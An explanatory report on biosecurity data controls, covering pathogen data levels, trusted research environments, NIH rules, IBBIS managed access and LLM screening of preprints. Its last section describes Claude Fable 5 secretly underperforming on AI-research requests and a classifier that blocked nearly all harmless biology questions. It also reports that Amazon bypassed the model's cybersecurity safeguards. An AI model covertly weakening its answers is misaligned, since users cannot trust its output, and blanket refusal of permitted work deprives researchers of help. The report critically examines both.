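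Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and an institutional or regional committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to a neutral body. Unlike most US research oversight, the rules would bind companies as well as scientists with government grants. Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that NIH should not be the permanent overseer because it funds much of the research, though it could write interim rules if Congress is slow to act.

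The proposal calls for the board's definitions to be objective, and criticises older policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated". Its draft levels use the same phrase as a placeholder for the board to replace with specific virus families, data types and quantities. Until then, two committees could easily put the same data set at different levels.

Several of the security measures also need more work. Hidden identifiers may not survive editing or laboratory work, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that keeping sensitive data masked throughout a research project may be impossible. They also suggest planting fake records to expose intruders, but a legitimate scientist who analysed one by accident would introduce an error into the scientific record.

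### How a trusted research environment works

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where approved researchers analyse data that they cannot take away. OpenSAFELY, which has operated in England since 2020, does this for health records. It covers the full general-practice records of more than 99% of the country's population, according to *OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024). In a typical environment of this kind, researchers can look at individual records through a remote desktop. OpenSAFELY does not allow even that. Two studies that used it, *A comprehensive high cost drugs dataset from the NHS in England* and *Eleven key measures for monitoring general practice clinical activity during COVID-19*, describe the procedure:

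1. The platform generates dummy data for an approved project, so that the researchers can develop their analysis without seeing a patient's record.
2. The researchers write their code using the dummy data and post it on a public website.
3. Once the code runs to the end and passes the platform's tests, they send it to the secure environment.
4. The code runs on the real records, which stay with the two companies that supply record systems to general practices.
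5. Reviewers check the summary results for anything that could identify a patient, and then release them.

The second study analysed the records of 48 million adults this way. It ran the same code separately at each company and combined the two sets of results, much as a meta-analysis combines studies. Anyone can read and reuse the code, so the method is more open than in many papers with public data. But readers need approval too if they want to repeat the analysis on the real records.

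Pathogen data would make the last step harder because a trained model is more difficult to review than a table of results. It consists of a vast number of parameters, and some of its training data may be recoverable from them. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore keep models trained on the most hazardous data inside the environment. Pannu agrees that controls on the data would achieve little if a scientist could publish such a model. Outside researchers studying where the model fails would need access to the environment, and a journal's reviewers might too.

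The examples that Bloomfield and colleagues cite also come from outside large-scale AI training, which might require special computing clusters. They want Congress to pay for a platform that small laboratories could use, with fees covering some of the running costs. Pannu would have universities and research collaborations run the environments to government standards, because many researchers have been unhappy with the ones that governments built. She hopes that a well-run environment could speed up research by bringing scattered data sets together. But *The Road to Hell Winds On*, a 2026 paper on the burden of maintaining British health data, warns that an environment may not hold the data needed for a particular question. It also reports that researchers on some publicly funded studies spend a great deal of time and money on applications and never receive everything they asked for.

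### Doubts about the premise

Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels "a vocabulary and set of hypotheses" that still need testing. The most important hypothesis is that a dangerous model would need functional data, which link a virus's genes to its behaviour. They think this because the behaviour of cells and whole organisms is complex and hard to predict from a genome alone. But they acknowledge that several models already use only genetic sequences to predict how well a virus will thrive. The scheme would need revising if models can generalise well enough from large amounts of less restricted data.

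Pannu raises the same doubt when she asks whether a model could "interpolate" around a small gap in its training data. She is reassured by Evo 2, which did little better than chance on the affected tasks. But Evo 2's developers excluded whole groups of viruses, mostly data that would be at level 1. Levels 3 and 4, the heaviest restrictions, would let a model train on those sequences and withhold only the functional data. Evo 2's result does not show what would happen in that case, so these levels have the least direct evidence to support them.

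Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with a particular kind of functional data and one without, and comparing them on both worrying and useful tasks. ESM3's developers made this kind of comparison for viral proteins. Bloomfield and colleagues want more such tests before the board settles on definitions.

Pannu favors acting before the risks are certain. She told Axios that people have repeatedly failed to predict how AI will advance, so society should prepare for the worst cases. Jack Clark drew nearly the opposite conclusion from GPT-2, that poor predictions are a bad basis for restrictions now. Pannu's position is stronger if the restrictions are easy to reverse, and the *Science* article asks governments to reassess them regularly. Governments can undo a restriction that proves pointless, unlike a release of data that prove dangerous, but scientists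 would still have lost the research they could have done in the meantime.

### The NIH rule on models trained on human genomes

NIH has faced a similar problem with human genetic data. Many people give their DNA to research on condition that only approved scientists see the data. When NIH asked the public for advice, it explained that a generative model trained on such data may memorise parts of them and reveal them to others. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, NIH's notice of 28 March 2025, therefore treats such a model, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data.

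The notice confusingly suggests that merely training a generative model on controlled data could violate the user agreement, but then says that approved users may continue to train models if NIH has approved that use. They may share the model or its parameters only with collaborators who also have approval. They must give up the model when the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project to keep using it. A separate provision bans putting controlled data into public AI tools, for instance by pasting them into a chatbot.

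These terms make independent checking very difficult. A scientist who doubts a published result can apply for the same data, but approval alone does not entitle her to the model, because she is not a collaborator. She would have to train her own, and if it behaved differently, she could not easily tell why. Once the original project closed, there might be no model left to compare with hers. NIH acknowledges that techniques exist to reduce leaks, yet the notice makes no exception for models that use them. The biosecurity proposal is at least meant to match each restriction to the risk.

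NIH called the ban on sharing a temporary pause and promised further guidance. The notice was still posted in August 2026, more than 16 months later, with no sign that NIH had withdrawn it. In December, NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy on controlled data, and NIH (2026) published the comments received by 18 March. No final version appears to have followed. AMIA (2026), a medical informatics association, asked NIH in its comments to support reproducible AI development within controlled environments. It also warned that rigid security standards would burden institutions with few resources.

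### Waiting times for controlled data

Scientists also have long experience of asking committees for data under the NIH system. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) reports that straightforward applications by a group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, took two to three months on average, and complicated ones up to six. One request to a Canadian partner took longer and needed approval from Canada's finance ministry. The Canadians believed that the USA PATRIOT Act, which also restricted research on anthrax, prevented them from letting the Americans download the raw files.

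*Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* reports similar waits from a survey of 80 people who had used dbGaP, NIH's archive of genetic and health data. Thirty remembered waiting less than three months for their first data, and another 30 three to four months. NIH may have become faster since. *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss*, published in 2026, states that the committee responsible for its data typically responds "within several weeks", but this is its authors' description, not a measurement.

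Applications for Scottish medical images linked to other records took an average of 66 days to approve, or 21 days excluding the time applicants took to answer the panel's questions, according to *The Scottish Medical Imaging Archive*. Hiring more reviewers would therefore shorten only part of the wait, while clearer forms might shorten the rest. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* reports a median of 28 days for a committee's decision and a mean of 40, which suggests that a minority of applicants waited much longer.

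Researchers often still have to wait for data after a committee approves their application. *UK research data resources based on primary care electronic health records* warns that published "access times" can be misleading because they often stop at the committee's decision. Ethics approval, training and contracts can add considerable delays. All these figures come from human health data, where committees mostly protect privacy. A pathogen committee would have to judge whether research could help someone cause a pandemic. That could take longer, though the committee might also receive far fewer applications.

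Bloomfield and colleagues cite complaints that NIH's committees take months, that some of their decisions seem arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. In response, they propose guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal, but they do not say how many days a committee should have.

### Testing the outbreak exemption against January 2020

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) objects that a two-month delay, though merely annoying in most research, could be disastrous at the start of a pandemic. Its author, an academic at the University of Virginia, otherwise admires the proposal. Immediate sharing of data on the new coronavirus was most valuable when nobody yet knew how dangerous the virus would be. Scientists openly shared its genome on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around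 the world were studying how the virus entered human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to select vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

The genome alone would probably have been at level 1, where a scientist needs little more than an account to get the data. This would have been a small obstacle if a suitable repository already existed. According to the essay, many of the later experiments would have been at level 3 or even 4, so scientists would have needed approval to use the data. Yet these experiments showed how the virus infects people and evades antibodies, which vaccine developers needed to know.

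Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem in their longer paper, which says that policymakers should remove the restrictions for any pathogen causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak". The *Science* article suggests that expert panels could make such exceptions. On 10 January, the outbreak was clearly ongoing, but experts could reasonably have disagreed about whether it was significant. If a panel had taken 28 days to decide, like the median committee at the Dementias Platform, it would have lifted the restrictions on 7 February. At the Scottish average of 66 days, it would have done so on 16 March, after the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic.

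An emergency panel should be faster than a committee that handles routine applications, but only if it is designed to be. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a survey of people who serve on data access committees, found that 37% of the committees require every member to consider a request and 41% require a unanimous decision. For 71% of the members, this work was not explicitly in their job description. The US biosecurity board, which had more experience with security questions, took about four months to settle its advice on the H5N1 papers. A panel appointed only after an outbreak began would almost certainly be too late.

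A better exemption would take effect automatically when doctors find a new virus in patients, and a panel could restore some restrictions later. The risk would shift from withholding useful data to releasing dangerous data, which the panel could not recall once published. That risk seems acceptable for data on the new virus, since it is already spreading and vaccine developers need the data at once. Data on deliberately enhanced versions could stay restricted, so the panel would have to decide only the hardest cases.

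Even an automatic exemption would come too late for research that had to happen before the outbreak. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Pannu says scientists could design COVID-19 vaccines quickly because years of work on the related SARS virus had shown which protein to target. Similar work on the next virus's relatives could be at level 3, and an exemption limited to the virus causing the outbreak might not cover it. Approved researchers could still do the work and publish their findings, but newcomers might not join them, as happened with the restricted mice and genes.

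Pannu also recalls that the Chinese researcher who shared the coronavirus genome did not ask his government for permission. A rule requiring permission could have discouraged him, whatever its exemptions. Access also depends on who controls the repository. The GISAID database has enabled rapid sharing of coronavirus sequences, but critics accuse it of blocking users capriciously. In October 2025 it unexpectedly stopped sending regular updates of its COVID-19 data to several services that track the virus's evolution. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* warns that a similar interruption would be devastating in the acute phase of the next pandemic.

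## Managed access to a published study, and screening of preprints

The biosecurity data levels are still a proposal, but scientists can already apply for the withheld parts of one published study. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that the software DNA manufacturers use to check orders did not reliably detect hazardous proteins redesigned with AI tools. They also reported that updated software detected many more. *Science* published the paper in October 2025, and a non-profit organisation holds the sensitive data and code and decides who may have them.

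### Two years from discovery to publication

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, found the weakness in autumn 2023 while preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. A US National Security Council official who saw their first paper there advised Horvitz against distributing it, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team kept the flaw confidential until a repair was available, as is usual in computer security, and worked privately with manufacturers and biosecurity organisations for ten months. Around July 2024 they used the industry's consortium to tell DNA manufacturers worldwide about the flaw and the updated software.

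In a Microsoft podcast, Wittmann says the first repair took a week or two and the first paper a month, but deciding what to publish took from a year and a half to nearly two years. That period overlapped with peer review and work on better repairs, so caution does not account for all of it. The team also posted a preprint in December 2024, about five months after informing the manufacturers, and the *Science* paper followed ten months later.

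Tessa Alexanian, one of the authors, says the *Science* paper restored a lot of information that the preprint had left out. *Science*'s peer reviewers had asked for some of the withheld details, which led the authors to look for a way to share them. Alexanian also says that protein designers found even the preprint more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biosecurity, because it contained data. Some of those earlier papers may have omitted data because their writers feared spreading hazards, which would have made it harder for readers to tell a real danger from a speculative one.

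### How the access arrangement works

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) holds the material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative launched IBBIS in February 2024 as an independent body to be based in Geneva (NTI, 2024). It also provides free, open-source software for screening DNA orders, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

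To decide what to withhold, the authors asked what someone could do with each item and whether publishing it would change the risk. This is a test of marginal risk, since the AI tools they had used were already open to anyone. They concluded that three kinds of material might make an attacker's work easier, and sorted them into tiers:

1. the redesigned protein sequences;
2. the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software caught;
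3. the code that produced them.

According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that is tailored to the material they receive and forbids them to disclose it. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, but does not state the amount. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over.

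Alexanian describes the rules as a list of reasons to exclude people, with access as the normal outcome. Applicants can meet one requirement by being affiliated with a recognisable institution, and those with no affiliation can explain why. IBBIS tells rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to respond, which addresses one of the complaints about NIH's data committees. But the response goes back to IBBIS, whose technical lead, Alexanian, helped write the study. An applicant who wants to challenge the findings would have more reason to trust an appeal to someone unconnected with the study.

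The arrangement allows for declassification "when risks subside", but Microsoft gives no criteria for deciding when they have. The risk falls as manufacturers install the updated software and rises if AI tools become better at designing proteins. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, also a co-author, would like such a study repeated every six months, because the AI tools it tested are already two years old. Regular tests would also give IBBIS evidence for reconsidering the tiers. Without a review date, material could stay restricted because nobody has asked for its release.

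Microsoft described the programme within days of the paper's publication, too early to report how it was working. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in July, also directs requests for data to IBBIS but gives no figures, so it is unclear how many people have applied, how many succeeded and how long they waited. Those numbers would be the best evidence of how much the arrangement hinders researchers. Counts of rejections, with reasons, would give at least some indication of whether it stops people who should not have the data.

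### Whether others can reproduce the result

Approved scientists with access to the second tier of data can recalculate how often the software caught the redesigned sequences, and those with access to the third can rerun the code that generated them. Retesting the screening software would also require its suppliers' cooperation. The 2026 follow-up numbers the four products it tested instead of naming them, so readers cannot tell which one performed badly.

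A scientist who has promised non-disclosure and later finds a mistake might be unable to show readers the sequences that prove it, so they would have to trust her or apply for access themselves. *Science* or IBBIS could ask an independent expert with access to confirm the error. Systematic reviewers would have a similar difficulty. They could use the published detection rates, but anything they recalculated from restricted data would need a method that readers without access could appraise.

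Other researchers could also repeat the study from scratch without asking IBBIS, because the AI tools are open source. That would test the general finding but not check the original figures, since a new set of sequences would give somewhat different results. A capable attacker could also repeat the study, so the tiers mainly hold back people who could not assemble the system themselves. Leaving viruses out of Evo 2's training data has much the same effect.

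No independent replication seems to have appeared so far. The twelve people who wrote the *Science* paper also wrote the follow-up, with one new co-author. The follow-up found that the best versions of the updated software still worked under harder conditions. It also cites a laboratory study of harmless proteins, co-written by Wittmann, which suggests that the AI tools tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both still function and escape the updated software. The laboratory study fills an important gap, because the *Science* paper had used computer predictions to judge which redesigned proteins would probably still work.

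### What the journal's acceptance changes

Microsoft says that, to its knowledge, this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. Six months earlier, Valda Vinson, one of the *Science* editors Microsoft thanks, had told the National Academies workshop that journals lacked a good general solution for such cases. In the workshop's proceedings, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), she says that editors usually consult several experts on whether to publish borderline papers at all. She adds that editors are less receptive to authors who want to protect intellectual property, and generally expect the data even if the code stays private.

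In 2012, the US biosecurity board wanted the H5N1 papers to be shared selectively but could not find a way to do it. Editors can now point to a working example. An author who later submits a hazardous paper can propose the same terms, which took only two sentences in the 2026 follow-up. Alexanian says IBBIS is already discussing similar arrangements with other groups.

This was an unusually easy case, however. The authors proposed the restrictions themselves, and a fix for the flaw already existed. The people who most needed the details were developers of screening software, a small community who largely knew one another. The H5N1 papers, by contrast, mattered to health officials in many countries, and nobody could make people immune to the virus before publication. Microsoft could also afford to fund the programme indefinitely, which few university laboratories could. If authors must pay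 for managed access, a journal may have to either reject a poorer group's paper or publish it in full. IBBIS or a research funder could prevent this by paying for storage and review whenever an editor requires them.

### Searching bioRxiv for dual-use research

*Science* had time to negotiate because it had not yet published the paper. Many biologists first post their work on bioRxiv, a preprint server like arXiv. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much potentially dangerous information bioRxiv already contains. They collected the titles and abstracts of preprints from 2024 and 2025 and narrowed them down in stages.

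| Stage | Preprints |
|---|---|
| Collected | 52,713 |
| Contained a listed keyword | 2,361 |
| Scored by a language model (the most recent) | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 232 |

The keywords included the names of pathogens, toxins and chemical weapons from a US policy on dual-use research and an international export-control list. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored each abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the research made a virus more harmful or described how to produce it. It scored each abstract three times, with the criteria in different orders. The researchers flagged a preprint if its average score on any criterion reached 3.

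They flagged 23.2% of the preprints that the model scored, but the flagged preprints are a much smaller share of bioRxiv as a whole. If the remaining preprints with keywords resembled the newest 1,000, the method would flag about 550 of the 52,713, or roughly 1%. The paper describes 52,000 preprints as screened, but only the keyword search covered that many.

A flag is also weak evidence of danger. A high score on one criterion is enough for a flag, and one of the criteria is whether the research involves a pathogen that could plausibly spread widely among people. A harmless vaccine study could therefore be flagged because of the virus it concerns. The model is also instructed to count indirect signs, such as the choice of an animal often used to study transmission. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a bat coronavirus study that their method flagged on three criteria, though they call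 it legitimate public-health research. They do not claim that the flagged preprints are dangerous or that restricting open science is the answer.

The preprint screening had no large-scale human check of its scores. As a control, 500 random bioRxiv preprints without keywords and 500 from arXiv were also scored, and the averages were close to zero. This shows that the method gives irrelevant papers low scores, but not that it can distinguish a dangerous influenza paper from an ordinary one, which an editor would need it to do. When a second model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the preprints with keywords, its average was about a sixth of GPT-4.1's (0.19 against 1.16), so the number of preprints flagged may depend heavily on which model does the scoring.

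GPT-4.1 also gave inconsistent answers across its three runs. The researchers measured agreement between the runs on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. By the usual standard, reliable conclusions need at least 0.80 and tentative ones at least 0.67. None of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, and eight reached 0.67. Agreement was lowest on whether an abstract described ways to obtain a dangerous agent (0.33) and on details relevant to weapons (0.40), arguably the two things a screener would most want to know. The paper also defines some criteria differently in different places, so its figures for individual criteria need particular caution.

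The method probably also misses hazardous work, because abstracts rarely contain the detailed methods needed to repeat an experiment. Searching for the names of known threats also works poorly for AI-designed biology. The abstract of the *Science* paper, for instance, names none of the pathogens, toxins or chemicals on the list, so the search would have missed the study even though its own authors considered parts of it too hazardous to publish.

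Sharma and colleagues released their scored data set so that others could verify their work. This makes their study easier to check than the one by Wittmann's team in *Science*, but it also gives everyone a list of open papers that a model rated as concerning. Wittmann's team restricted access to similar information, the record of which sequences escaped detection. The preprint list is probably less useful to an attacker because the scores are so unreliable. Researchers with a more accurate list would have to decide, as Wittmann's team did, whether to publish it.

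### What wider screening would cost

Preprint servers already do some screening. Sharma and colleagues describe bioRxiv's screening as quicker and shallower than a journal's, and say its policy on dual-use research has not meaningfully changed since generative AI became common. They base this partly on a 2023 casebook and do not report how many papers bioRxiv has held back. Some journals ask authors about dual-use oversight in a general reporting checklist, but only at publication and in a free-text box. Such checklists need not take authors much time. STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals* describes a 2024 trial in which software filled in the checklist and authors confirmed or completed the answers.

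This method flagged about 550 preprints from two years, or about five a week. If a server had an expert check each one, and each check took two hours, the work would fill roughly a third of one person's working time. The salary would be modest, but the server would need access to specialists in several fields, and difficult cases would take far longer than two hours. The server would also need someone with the authority to refuse a paper and someone to hear appeals.

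Wrongly held papers could be the larger problem. If one preprint in 1,000 needed restriction, which is only a guess, there would be about 53 in the whole collection. Even if the method caught every one, around nine in ten flagged preprints would be false positives. A hold of a few days would do little harm to most of them. But the keywords include influenza A, the COVID-19 virus and mpox, so during an outbreak the queue would grow just when scientists most needed the papers in it. Screening would therefore need an outbreak exemption, as would the limits on pathogen data.

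Authors who disliked waiting could also post their work elsewhere. At the National Academies workshop, Alex John London of Carnegie Mellon University said that computational biologists share their results through code repositories, model-hosting sites, conference talks and social media as well as papers. Screening one server would catch careless authors more reliably than determined ones. It might still be worthwhile, because most people who write hazardous papers presumably mean no harm and might welcome a warning.

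Sharma and colleagues recommend milder measures than holding papers. Authors could tick a box to declare possible dual-use content, or journals could publish abstracts openly and give the detailed methods only to verified researchers. Ticking a box takes almost no effort but depends on authors recognising the problem. Restricting methods would extend to many papers what *Science* did for one, and would needlessly hinder reviewers and other scientists whenever the methods were harmless. The researchers also suggest using their scores to decide which papers to leave out of AI training data, where an error would exclude a useful paper without its author ever finding out.

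The workshop's speakers doubted that any single threshold would work. Gigi Gronvall explained that people judge cases individually because it is nearly impossible to predict how a computer design will perform in a laboratory or what an attacker might do with it. Lynda Stuart suggested basing decisions on what a design is supposed to do and how easily and accurately someone could make it. These criteria are better than checking whether an abstract mentions a dangerous virus, but only an expert who has read the whole paper can apply them. A language model may therefore be more useful for prioritizing papers for expert review than for deciding which ones the public may see.

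Safeguards can also apply before or after publication. Alexanian notes that a biological design cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it, which is why checks on DNA orders can reduce the risk so much. These checks affect people who place suspicious orders, not readers, though Diggans warns against making manufacturers the only barrier. Funders can act earlier. Slides from the same workshop, the National Academies' *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025), present a Bio Funders Compact, in which funders publicly commit to reviewing biosecurity before they pay for a project. A scientist could then change an experiment before spending years on results she may not be allowed to publish. A review at that stage would miss work that needs no grant and hazards that nobody foresaw, possibly including the one Horvitz and Wittmann discovered.

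## Claude Fable 5: blocked questions, hidden limits and verified access

An AI company can restrict what scientists ask its models. Anthropic changed its rules several times for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the first model in the company's Mythos class that anyone could use. Two months earlier, Anthropic had judged a model of that class too dangerous for general release. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that a small number of trusted organisations also got Mythos 5, the same model without the strict safeguards on biology and computer security.

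Fable 5 redirected almost every biology question. By 12 June, Anthropic had apologised for secretly limiting the model's help with AI research and had taken it offline in response to a US government order.

### Biology questions at launch

If Fable 5's biology classifier flags a request, a weaker Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The weaker model was Opus 4.8 at first and later Opus 5, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide by the life sciences consultancy IntuitionLabs. Users see a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back.

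Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Because classifiers make mistakes, developers must choose between blocking more harmless questions and letting more dangerous ones through. If Anthropic blocked only questions that looked dual-use or clearly harmful, some dangerous ones that the classifier had misjudged would get through. It therefore also blocks some questions that are very likely harmless, which it calls a safety margin. At launch, the margin was wide enough to block questions from people who wanted help understanding their own lab results.

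Anthropic's main reason was that, in its own assessments, Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help, including capabilities that the person could not find anywhere else. It also argued that good and bad purposes are hard to tell apart. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A narrower classifier would have taken longer to build and test, and Anthropic did not want to delay the model by weeks or months for users in every other field.

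Compared with a delay for everyone, biologists lost little from the block. They missed an improvement but could still use the Claude models they had used the day before. But those who tried Fable 5 found it unreliable. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped partway through a task. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

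According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic said at launch that false positives occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate for biologists could be much higher, because most people use Claude for something else. If one session in 30 concerned biology and the classifier interrupted all of them, the average would still be about 3%.

Fallbacks could also distort a systematic review even when no request is refused. According to Anthropic's help pages, quoted by IntuitionLabs, material the user did not type, such as a connected file or a search result, can trigger a block. Someone who asks Fable to screen 3,000 abstracts on influenza vaccines might therefore get some decisions from Fable and others from Opus, depending on how each abstract is worded. If Opus wrongly excluded more studies than Fable, the review would mostly lose studies that describe the virus in detail, and their results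 could differ from the rest. IntuitionLabs advises research teams to record which model produced each answer and log every fallback. Reviewers could then check the affected abstracts by hand.

### Hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety, disclosed another restriction that, unlike the biology block, users would not be told about. If Fable detected a request for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure used to train large language models, it would still answer, but less effectively than it could. Goldman reports that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

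Five days before the release, Anthropic published an essay on the danger that AI systems might develop their successors without human control. The company said it was limiting Fable's help because it was concerned about accelerating AI development. It probably hid the limits to make them harder to evade, since a user who sees a refusal can rephrase the question or go to another company.

But secrecy also makes a model unsafe to use in research. A scientist comparing Fable with its competitors could have published its deliberately weakened answers as its true performance. Another, using it to improve a training method, could have abandoned a good idea because of bad advice. Neither would have known to correct the error. The low share of traffic affected (0.03%) does not solve this problem, because someone who received a poor answer could not tell whether it had been deliberately weakened.

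Nathan Lambert, who had recently led work on open models at the research institute AI2, called Anthropic "anti-science". His own post, *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, is more measured. He accepts that new classifiers will produce false positives and had expected Anthropic to restrict AI research eventually. He lost more trust over the "silent manipulation" than he would have over an open restriction. He also argues that a few companies should not control access to the best research tools, because science depends on independent people testing each other's ideas. He thinks Anthropic should have created a programme giving academics and non-profit researchers access without these safeguards.

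Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, was more concerned about the reputation of AI safety. He wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopolistic behaviour. In Anthropic's defence, it had published the policy in the system card. But few users would have found one paragraph in 319 pages, and those who did would still not have known when the policy was applied to them.

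Jeremy Howard, who had been undecided about OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, now thought that Anthropic had chosen "the opposite of the safe path". The company would keep using its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for everyone else's. He expected the technology to advance anyway and power to become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that the limits would also affect people developing AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. They could run into both restrictions at once. One reader of Lambert's post, who works on language models for genomes, had decided not even to try Fable.

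On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and told Goldman that it would make the limits visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

This answered the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's, since the limits stayed in place. His objection is hard to dismiss, because Anthropic's largest competitors have their own powerful models and the limits probably hinder academics and small companies the most. Anthropic had argued in its essay that a slowdown would have to be coordinated worldwide, or the least cautious developers would catch up. Limiting only its customers may therefore affect who does AI research more than how fast the field moves. Anthropic has also not done what Lambert suggested. As of late November 2026, it had verification programmes for computer security and the life sciences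 but apparently none for AI development.

### The government's order

On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the US government had issued an export control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls usually restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology to other countries, but this order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, presumably because it had no way to check each user's nationality.

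In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*, Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology suspects that officials wanted to block everyone, Americans included, and used export controls because these were the available legal tool. Swire, who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, compares the order to the early 1990s, when the United States treated encryption software as a munition and tightly restricted its export. The Clinton administration loosened many of those rules later in the decade.

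The order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards on computer security. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* adds that Amazon's chief executive called the administration, which was also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* says the government was also concerned about chemical and biological weapons, but accounts of what Amazon found mention only computer security.

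The Center for AI Safety sets out the case for government intervention. Anthropic had decided that releasing the model without safeguards would pose too great a risk to computer security. If people could easily get around Fable 5's safeguards, the public had access to something that its own developer considered too dangerous. People would expect a government to act on a comparable threat from any other technology.

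The strength of this case depends on how easy the bypass was and how much it unlocked. Anthropic admitted that Fable's safeguards had weaknesses, but said no developer can currently prevent every bypass and that it tries to make each one narrow or very hard to find. According to people familiar with Amazon's findings, the bypass let Fable write demonstrations that a software flaw is real. Defenders use these to understand and repair flaws, but attackers could use them too. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and saw a copy of the findings, wrote that they involved prompts for defensive work and no mass exploitation of the model. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said the weakness did not appear to be unique to Anthropic's models. If he is right, the government had little reason to single out Fable, though the weakness could still be dangerous.

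The public cannot settle this disagreement because Amazon's findings circulated privately. Anthropic had also brought in an outside specialist to help assess them, so not everyone who examined them was independent of the company.

Stamos organised an open letter in which nearly 150 security leaders called on the administration to reverse the order. They argued that the order would slow down the people who try to fix software before criminals attack it. Scientific American cites Mozilla as an example of what such people can do with these models. Mozilla said that its Firefox team had identified 271 vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview and later fixed them. This was an earlier model, so the example shows how valuable this class of models can be to defenders but does not measure what they lost in June. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey feared that, in the longer term, customers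 abroad would turn from American companies to Chinese ones.

The withdrawal lasted about 18 days. HLTH (2026) reported on 3 July that Anthropic had restored access to both models, and pharmaphorum mentions reports that the company had reassured the government by adding safeguards. If so, the order may have led to a safer model, but no one has published a comparison of the safeguards before and after.

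Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it was withdrawn, so probably few scientists depended on it. The precedent matters more, because a team that builds a long systematic review around a company's model now has to consider that a government may withdraw it halfway through. The team would not face that risk with a downloaded open-weight model.

### The retrained biology classifier

In the weeks before 7 August, Anthropic rewrote its "constitution" for the biology classifier, the list of rules for what the classifier should block. The new version described harmless uses in much more detail. After consulting internal and external experts, Anthropic produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

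The original block had by then lasted 59 days, but users could reach the model for only about 41 of them.

IntuitionLabs reports that after the change, fallbacks of all kinds fell by roughly 67% on the Claude website, 17% in the programming tool Claude Code and 7% on the platform for software developers. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on each product and other fallbacks stayed the same, biology had caused nearly four-fifths of all fallbacks on the website but only about a twelfth on the developer platform. Most of the benefit therefore probably went to people asking ordinary questions on the website.

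The 85% figure counts only redirections. In its announcement, Anthropic did not report how many of the remaining redirections were false positives or how many dangerous questions the new classifier missed. Students, patients and doctors should have noticed a large improvement, but a virologist might have noticed almost none, because Fable 5 continued to redirect questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

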